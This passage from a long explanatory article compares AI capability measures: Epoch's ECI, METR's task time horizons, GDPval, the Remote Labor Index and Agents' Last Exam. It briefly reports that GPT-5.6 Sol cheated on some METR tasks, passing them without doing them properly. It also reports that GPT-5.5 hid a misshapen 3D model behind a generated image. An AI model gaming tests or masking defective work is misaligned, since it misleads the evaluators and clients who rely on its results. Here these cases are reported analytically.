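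A forecaster could try to put a job on the scale by estimating its difficulty. If a paralegal's work had a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 174 should complete about 35% of it. But this method is least reliable for work that AI cannot do yet. Estimating the difficulty and slope requires several models to attempt the work, and if they all fail, the results provide little information about either number. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

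Using people as reference points creates another problem, because a person's position on the scale depends heavily on which tests the index includes. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, as ARC-AGI-3 was at first. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds several levels of human performance to the scale but acknowledges serious objections to placing people and AI on a single axis.

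Even the meaning of the distance between two values is open to question. Epoch intends a ten-point gain on its index to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the statistical model, not on any natural unit of intelligence.

### Detecting a change of pace

The ECI is probably most useful for showing whether progress is speeding up. Its values have no absolute meaning, but they can still be used to compare growth rates. If Epoch doubled the size of its units, every growth rate would halve and the ratio between any two would stay the same.

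These are some of the leading models in Epoch's table, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Scores have grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. This difference may overstate how much faster AI gained ability at work in general, because many of the benchmarks consist of mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, the kind that reasoning helps with most.

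There may have been another jump in November 2026. Globaia, which charts Epoch's index, shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. If Claude Fable 5 was at 162.5 in June, growth of 14 points a year would have given about 168. But Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds data, which can change old values. Globaia's chart has GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than the table above, so the six-point excess is not much larger than the shifts between versions of the index. A single model is also weak evidence of a new trend. Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting acceleration on a simple case with one sudden change of pace, and acknowledge that a real acceleration might be gradual.

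Benchmarks are still the cheapest way to look for such a change. Ho and colleagues' calculation takes seconds and uses existing scores, and anyone with access to the models can repeat many of the tests. New tests are getting more expensive, and some cost millions of dollars, but Adamczewski expects people to pay for them because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI improves. Burnham argues that even a test that is saturated on release is useful, since it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He thinks there is room for a new benchmark as long as someone can spend half a day trying and failing to get AI to do a useful task.

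## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI ability by the length of tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure partly because single benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models released years apart.

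The horizon does not measure how long a model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR starts with tasks that a computer can grade. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the one file of a certain type from a list of four, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

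METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. For 21 tasks in the original suite, researchers had to estimate the length instead. Each model attempts each task about eight times, using a scaffold that gives it tools, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. Kwa and colleagues' formula can be written as:

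p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

On the original suite, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 = 0.58. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which give a β of 0.81. The two curves predict these success rates:

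| Length of task for a person | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 9% |

Claude's 50% horizon is more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer. The two models are about equally reliable on short tasks, and Claude's advantage is on longer tasks, which it still often fails. The difference in how quickly their success rates fall as tasks get longer could partly be noise, since METR's confidence interval for Claude's 50% horizon runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

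### Reliability above 50%

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though both doubled at nearly the same rate. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this is not a reliable estimate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

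A model that succeeds 50% of the time overall can still be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gives mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with only some of the failures, so a completed task costs more than it would if retries were independent. But an employer who can tell in advance which tasks the model always gets right can give it those and get far better than 50% reliability.

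### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026 METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks, which gave longer horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 than the figures above. The table uses results from the newer suite where they are available. The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information.

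| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

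In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

The speed of the trend depends on which years and which tasks go into the calculation:

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4x |
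| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6x |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10x |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17x |

Most of the drop from 207 days to 89 comes from leaving out the earlier years, when progress was slower. Starting in 2024 gives 109 days even with the original tasks. The rest came with the move to the new task suite, which raised the estimates for recent models, GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The new suite lowered the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper as well. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Short windows also contain few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025, and placed little confidence in a trend based on them alone.

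Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's update of November 2026, which means the horizon grows about tenfold a year. A forecaster who uses a doubling time of 89 days instead would expect the horizon to grow almost three times as much over two years.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people,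 because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks.

### Too few long tasks

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to estimate the model's horizon. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's David Rein had already called the measurements "extremely noisy" when discussing Claude Opus 4.6, according to Lee.

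Because there are so few long tasks, how a handful of attempts are scored can decide the result. In June METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it got a passing score without properly doing the task. METR did not consider the figures robust. The lowest estimate counts these attempts as failures, which may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a badly protected test might have been able to do the task honestly. The highest counts them as successes, even though an employer can't use a result obtained by cheating.

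METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The exponential trend continued, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

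### Whose hours they are

An experienced employee can finish a task in much less time than a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a few programming tasks from METR's own work. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI success matched what the contractors' times predicted. A ten-hour horizon in contractor time could therefore correspond to between 33 minutes and two hours of a maintainer's work. METR advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

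METR times skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and mostly attended highly ranked universities. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they are a small and biased sample. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of its average completion times. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed attempts would raise METR's time horizons by 28–47%, because the successful times understate how hard the tasks are for people.

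### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

The time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers this premise flawed. Within METR's own suite, however, the premise fits the data well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time people took explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success.

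METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle with longer tasks because they have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one step. A longer task offers more chances to go wrong, so success depends on noticing mistakes and recovering. In a sample of failed attempts, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, while o1 did so in two of 32. This explanation applies only to tasks whose parts depend on one another, so METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

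Even in software, difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the two-to-30-minute range.

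The relationship between task length and success disappears on more varied work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, compared AI success with the hours a human would need on the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance projects that includes design, architecture, video and data analysis. For the three models it tested, success was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which may be quick for a professional, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

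The best of the three models matched the professional on only 15.8% of projects, so a gradual decline in success as projects get longer would be hard to detect. But the fit between length and success is poor enough that the Center for AI Safety decided not to report time horizons for the index, though it accepts that length predicts difficulty in specific fields such as coding. The most likely explanation for both results is that length matters among similar tasks, but differences between kinds of work outweigh it in a mixed set.

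In OpenAI's records of its own research work, AI agents' success varied with both the length and the kind of task. The news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a success rate of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The kind of task was therefore a better guide to whether an agent would succeed than which of these two length bands the task fell into.

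### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than the work in most jobs. They come with complete instructions, a computer can grade them, and they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length.

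METR answers the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic by noting that AI success improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. If the same is true of ordinary work, messiness delays automation by a fixed time but does not stop it. This argument is weakened by the fact that a computer could grade even the messier tasks in that comparison. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

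Data from inside AI companies give a much shorter horizon. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

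Much of this gap may come from measuring task length by different people's hours. If company tasks are timed for experienced staff, and METR's contractors take five to 18 times as long, adjusting for that alone would shrink the gap to a factor of two to eight. Task messiness could explain the rest.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. This finding is harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If staff began delegating harder tasks, a constant success rate would conceal progress.

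### The horizon a job requires

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that many readers misread METR's first chart as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It points out that the horizon is measured in the hours a newcomer would need, that the tasks are tidy, and that they cover mainly software work. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

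Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone. New employees often start to be useful after about that long, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background as a person does. Their central estimate for reaching this milestone on software tasks was mid-2029. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's one working week, it would reach one month in only about seven months.

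The AI Futures Project, which bases its forecasts partly on this trend, uses a higher threshold. It first required a three-year horizon for AI that could take over programming at an AI company, then lowered this to one year. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, it takes 5.6 doublings to reach one working year of 2,000 hours and 7.2 to reach three. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lower requirement makes the date about six months earlier, 20 months away instead of 26. At the old rate of 207 days per doubling, it makes the date 11 months earlier. Requiring 80% reliability adds about eight months at the faster rate, if the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long. None of these dates applies to most jobs, because the calculation uses only software horizons.

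There is no single horizon at which AI could automate most jobs, because jobs differ in the length of their tasks. Hospital typists write up one dictation after another, and each may take minutes. A system with a one-hour horizon at 99.9% reliability could be more useful to the hospital than one with a one-month horizon at 50%. A long horizon matters much more for managing a year-long building project, because the manager has to keep track of decisions made months earlier. But even that project consists of many separate tasks, and the manager can correct mistakes along the way.

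A horizon measured in hours also leaves out price. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person is better value than an AI system. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

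### Straight lines and exponential curves

The best models gain about 14 ECI points a year, which is a straight line, while their time horizons grow exponentially. Both can describe the same progress. In METR's sample, Naam reports, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon:

ECI = constant + 5 × log₂(80% horizon)

A steady gain of 14 points a year is then 2.8 doublings of the horizon, so the horizon grows about sevenfold a year and doubles every 4.3 months. People who call AI progress steady and people who call it exponential may be looking at the same models on different scales.

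METR defends its exponential curve because it fits the horizons much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, because the data show no slowdown from which to estimate where growth would level off. This comparison shows how the horizon has grown, but not how fast ability has. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each added unit always represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes illustrates the problem, because a doubling there represents less improvement than one elsewhere.

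The effect of each doubling of the horizon on automation depends on how much work it adds. Suppose a firm divides its staff time equally among ten bands of task length: one to two hours, two to four hours, and so on up to 1,024 hours. Each doubling then lets AI complete another tenth of the firm's work, so exponential growth in the horizon produces steady growth in the share of work AI can complete. If the firm instead spends 90% of its time on tasks shorter than eight hours, all the doublings beyond eight hours add only a tenth in total. To convert a horizon into a share of work, a forecaster needs to know how much time people spend on tasks of each length and how reliable and cheap the AI has to be.

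## Tests made from paid work

Some researchers give AI work that people are already paid to do and ask experienced judges whether the result is good enough. The two best-known tests of this kind have produced very different results. Professionals rated the best model's work at least as good as an expert's in about three-quarters of comparisons on GDPval, but the best model matched the professional on fewer than one in six projects on the Remote Labor Index.

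### GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. To choose them, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the O*NET tasks are digital. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists all 44, from lawyers and software developers to registered nurses and concierges.

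Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In one example, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a possible client, using a price list and international health standards. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

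Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's product with the human's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The published scores use 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

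In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, the highest score of the seven models tested. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score was 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro earned that score by winning 60% and tying 14%.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the experts would score above 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 43%, lose 43% and score 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore still short of parity with the experts, while GPT-5.2 Pro was well past it.

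Neither score measures the share of work that AI can do. Graders compare the AI's report with an expert's, so a poor report can win if the expert's is worse, and a usable one loses if the expert's is slightly better. The average also gives every occupation the same weight, so concierges count as much as nurses, although there are far more nurses. For nurses, the test covers only work such as writing a care plan, not looking after the patient.

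### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects, most of them from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The researchers paid experienced freelancers an average of $41 for samples of their past work. The projects include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

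Each project has a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three judges take the point of view of a reasonable client and assess whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether the client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in the first round, but this is weak evidence that they judged well, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every project that had passed, and two researchers re-judged 50 random projects without finding one that the judges had wrongly rejected.

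These scores come from the paper and from the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*:

| System | Automation rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | By February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | By February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | July 2026 |

Claude Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in late July 2026. That was before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so 15.8% probably understates what the best models can now do.

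Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8% without explaining the change. The lower figure matches 38 passes out of 240 projects. No whole number of passes out of 240 gives 16.1%, but 38 out of 236 does, so the first count may have left out four projects. The difference is small compared with the sampling error. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the true rate could be between about 12% and 21%.

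### An engagement ring, from brief to verdict

One client wanted a copy of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut centre stone (an oval with pointed ends) instead of a rectangular emerald-cut one. The freelancer had to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. The only input was an image containing a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

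In the July 2026 round, each AI system worked on a virtual Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including several for 3D design. A second AI system acted as a demanding client, opening the files and checking them against the brief. The first system revised its work until the second approved it or the money ran out.

Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude, rounded design. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept the ring as finished work.

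The ring therefore adds nothing to the automation rate, just as an empty file would. Failures were much cruder in the first round. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupt or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A model can improve a great deal, from producing corrupt files to producing a ring with bad prongs, while its automation rate stays the same. The rate could rise quickly once many projects are nearly good enough.

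Mazeika and colleagues added a second score to detect this hidden progress. Judges choose which of two AI systems produced work closer to acceptable, and these choices are converted into ratings with a formula like the one used for chess players. In October 2025, newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, even though all of them failed at least 97% of the projects.

### Why the scores are so far apart

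The gap was even wider when both tests had results from the same month. In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A third test, *APEX-Agents* (2026), helps to explain why. The company Mercor built it from tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham compare the three:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
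|---|---|---|---|
| Usual product | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, images, audio | Written answers |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had already done them for clients | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant files too |
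| Judge | A human expert | A human judge | An AI model with a list of facts to check |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Task length is probably not the main reason for the gap. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet its scores were less than half of GDPval's. Within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer, as described in the previous section.

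The kind of product matters more, because AI models are generally weaker at images, sound and 3D shapes than at text, and the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual or audio work. The AI systems were also at a disadvantage because they worked on Linux, which does not run Photoshop or Fusion 360. Many designers use these programs, but the AI systems had to use less capable substitutes, while the freelancers could use any software they liked.

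Freelance projects also tend to have several parts that must all be right. One project requires a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. If a system got each of the six parts right 80% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would complete the whole project only 26% of the time. By contrast, many GDPval tasks require a single report or spreadsheet.

The choice of projects pushed the scores further apart. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information. That makes sense for comparing models, but it makes the automation rate too low as an estimate for freelance work in general. Suppose writing makes up a tenth of freelance work and AI can do 80% of it. Adding it would raise Claude Fable 5's rate from 15.8% to about 22%. GDPval, by contrast, includes plenty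 of writing and research, the work that language models do best.

The different judging rules probably don't explain much of the gap. The Remote Labor Index is sometimes more lenient than GDPval, because its judges overlook minor flaws of the kind found in the freelancer's own work, while on GDPval a small flaw can be enough for the expert to win. But the Remote Labor Index is much stricter about serious faults, because a project fails if no client would accept it, whereas a GDPval product only has to beat the expert's version.

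### Better models or a better set-up

Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. In the first round, a session lasted an hour by default, no run could cost more than $30, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce. In July 2026, each system had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip if it needed one, the critic described above, and a budget of $50. Claude Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more per token. The Center for AI Safety did not publish scores for the 2025 models under these conditions, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the gain came from better models.

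Two comparisons suggest that better models account for much of the rise in scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75%, even though the testers had installed more software and extended the time limit before testing it. In July, Claude Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 with the same tools. Fable's larger budget may have helped, although the testers set both budgets high enough for most projects to finish within them.

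The set-up affects GDPval scores too. Many of GPT-5's failures there were obvious formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDF files. The researchers wrote a general instruction telling the model to check all its work carefully and view it as an image. They also gave the model a better scaffold, which included choosing the best of four attempts. The share of attempts in which the model viewed its work as an image rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared. The instruction raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

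### Prices and checking

The automation rate shows whether AI can do a project, but not whether it can do it more cheaply than a person. For a project that cost the client $100, an AI run that used up its $150 budget would be a bad bargain even if it succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the total price of all the projects if the client always chooses the cheapest method that works:

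autoflation = 1 − (total cost with the cheapest method for each project) / (total cost with people only)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when freelancers do them. AI completes the first for $10 and the second for $250, and fails the third. Its automation rate is 67%. But the client would use AI only for the first project and pay $910 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is only 9%.

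Successes can also be concentrated in cheap projects. Manus completed six projects (2.5%) in the first round, but those projects were worth only $1,720 (1.2%) of the $143,991 total. With so few successes, the difference could be due to chance.

The price of running a model also leaves out the cost of checking its work. OpenAI found that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but acknowledged that this counts only the model's running time and fees. Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. With a single try:

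expected hours = r + (1 − p) × T

Trying the model first saves time whenever p, the chance that its result is usable, is greater than r / T, where r is the review time and T is the time the expert takes to do the task. For a seven-hour task with a one-hour review, p has to be above 14%. If every win or tie on GDPval were usable, a model that scored 74% would cut the expected time from 7 hours to 2.8.

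By the same formula, trying a model first can save time even if its automation rate is low. At Claude Fable 5's rate of 15.8%, it would save time on an average freelance project of 28.9 hours as long as reviewing the model's work took less than about 4.6 hours. The judges took only 11 minutes on average in the first round, although they had the freelancer's version to compare with and many of the failures were obvious. The saving would be at most about 16%, and the freelancer would still do most of the work.

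### Why AI can't yet do the judging

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated one. It is an AI agent that opens both deliverables in the proper programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four older systems, in line with the human judges. Then they gave it work from two newer models:

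| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automation rate only about doubled between the older systems and GPT-5.5, but the automated judge's scores implied that it had grown more than fivefold. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can be useful for comparing them.

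A project to redesign a flat shows how an automated judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan with measurements, furniture layout ideas and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at operating such software. The automated judge therefore tends to miss the same faults as the systems whose work it checks.

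GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agree with one another (71%). But agreement on single comparisons doesn't rule out a consistent bias, which would distort the overall result. A later version of *GDPval* notes that models often favour their own responses, and OpenAI does not use the grader as a replacement for experts.

### Agents' Last Exam

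*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses work that ordinary computer programs can score, so that it doesn't need human judges. Professionals submit projects that took them days or weeks, and engineers turn these into tasks with a hidden reference solution. By June 2026 the collection had 1,490 tasks, about a fifth of them still waiting for a final check. The tasks cover 55 fields of digital work, such as manufacturing, law and agriculture. Only 150 tasks are public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

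Most tasks set a minimum requirement and then measure quality. When the task is to program a machine that cuts metal parts, for example, the scoring program first checks whether the tool would crash into anything. If it would, the score is zero. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished surface matches the reference. A few tasks with visual results still need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall opinion.

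In the first results, GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, did best, with full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. It got full marks on 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and on none of the 38 tasks in the hardest group, where no system solved more than one. Claude Fable 5 did slightly worse overall, at 22.0%, although its score on the Remote Labor Index was two and a half times GPT-5.5's. The choice of work can therefore change which model looks best.

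Scores have since risen. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 gets full marks on 38.2% of tasks in the original version of the test, and GPT-6 Astra on 34.2%. The test gets a new set of public tasks about every six months, according to Snorkel AI, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 63.2% on the original version with partial credit and 38.2% without it. The lower figure is closer to the automation rate, which also gives no partial credit. Readers need to check which figure a developer is quoting.

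The tasks are cheap for AI to attempt. Claude Opus 5.5's run cost about $1,340 for 147 tasks, or $24 per task that earned full marks. The smaller GPT-6 Sol cost about $7 per success and succeeded on 32.2% of tasks. An employer would pay more than this because the testers identify successes by comparing attempts with a reference solution. An employer ordering new work has no such solution and has to pay a person to check every attempt.

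Using a program to score the work also limits what the test can include. Sun and colleagues reject tasks such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, because no program can measure whether the design is good. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. But clients often pay for original designs, and the Remote Labor Index can include them because people judge the results.

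### Work that the tests leave out

All of these tests cover only work done on a computer, so none includes a roofer's job. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, or a team, such as project management. It excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on personal data, on a company's own software or on knowledge that experts find hard to put into words.

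The AI systems never have to find out what a client wants, because they start with a complete brief. On the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did the project supplied this brief, and the researchers made sure that nothing important was missing. A paralegal, by contrast, often has to notice that a document is missing and phone someone to get it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request contained less context. The tests also allow only one delivery, while a client would usually comment on a draft. This can count against AI, since a freelancer who made the ring with crude prongs could have fixed them after a complaint.

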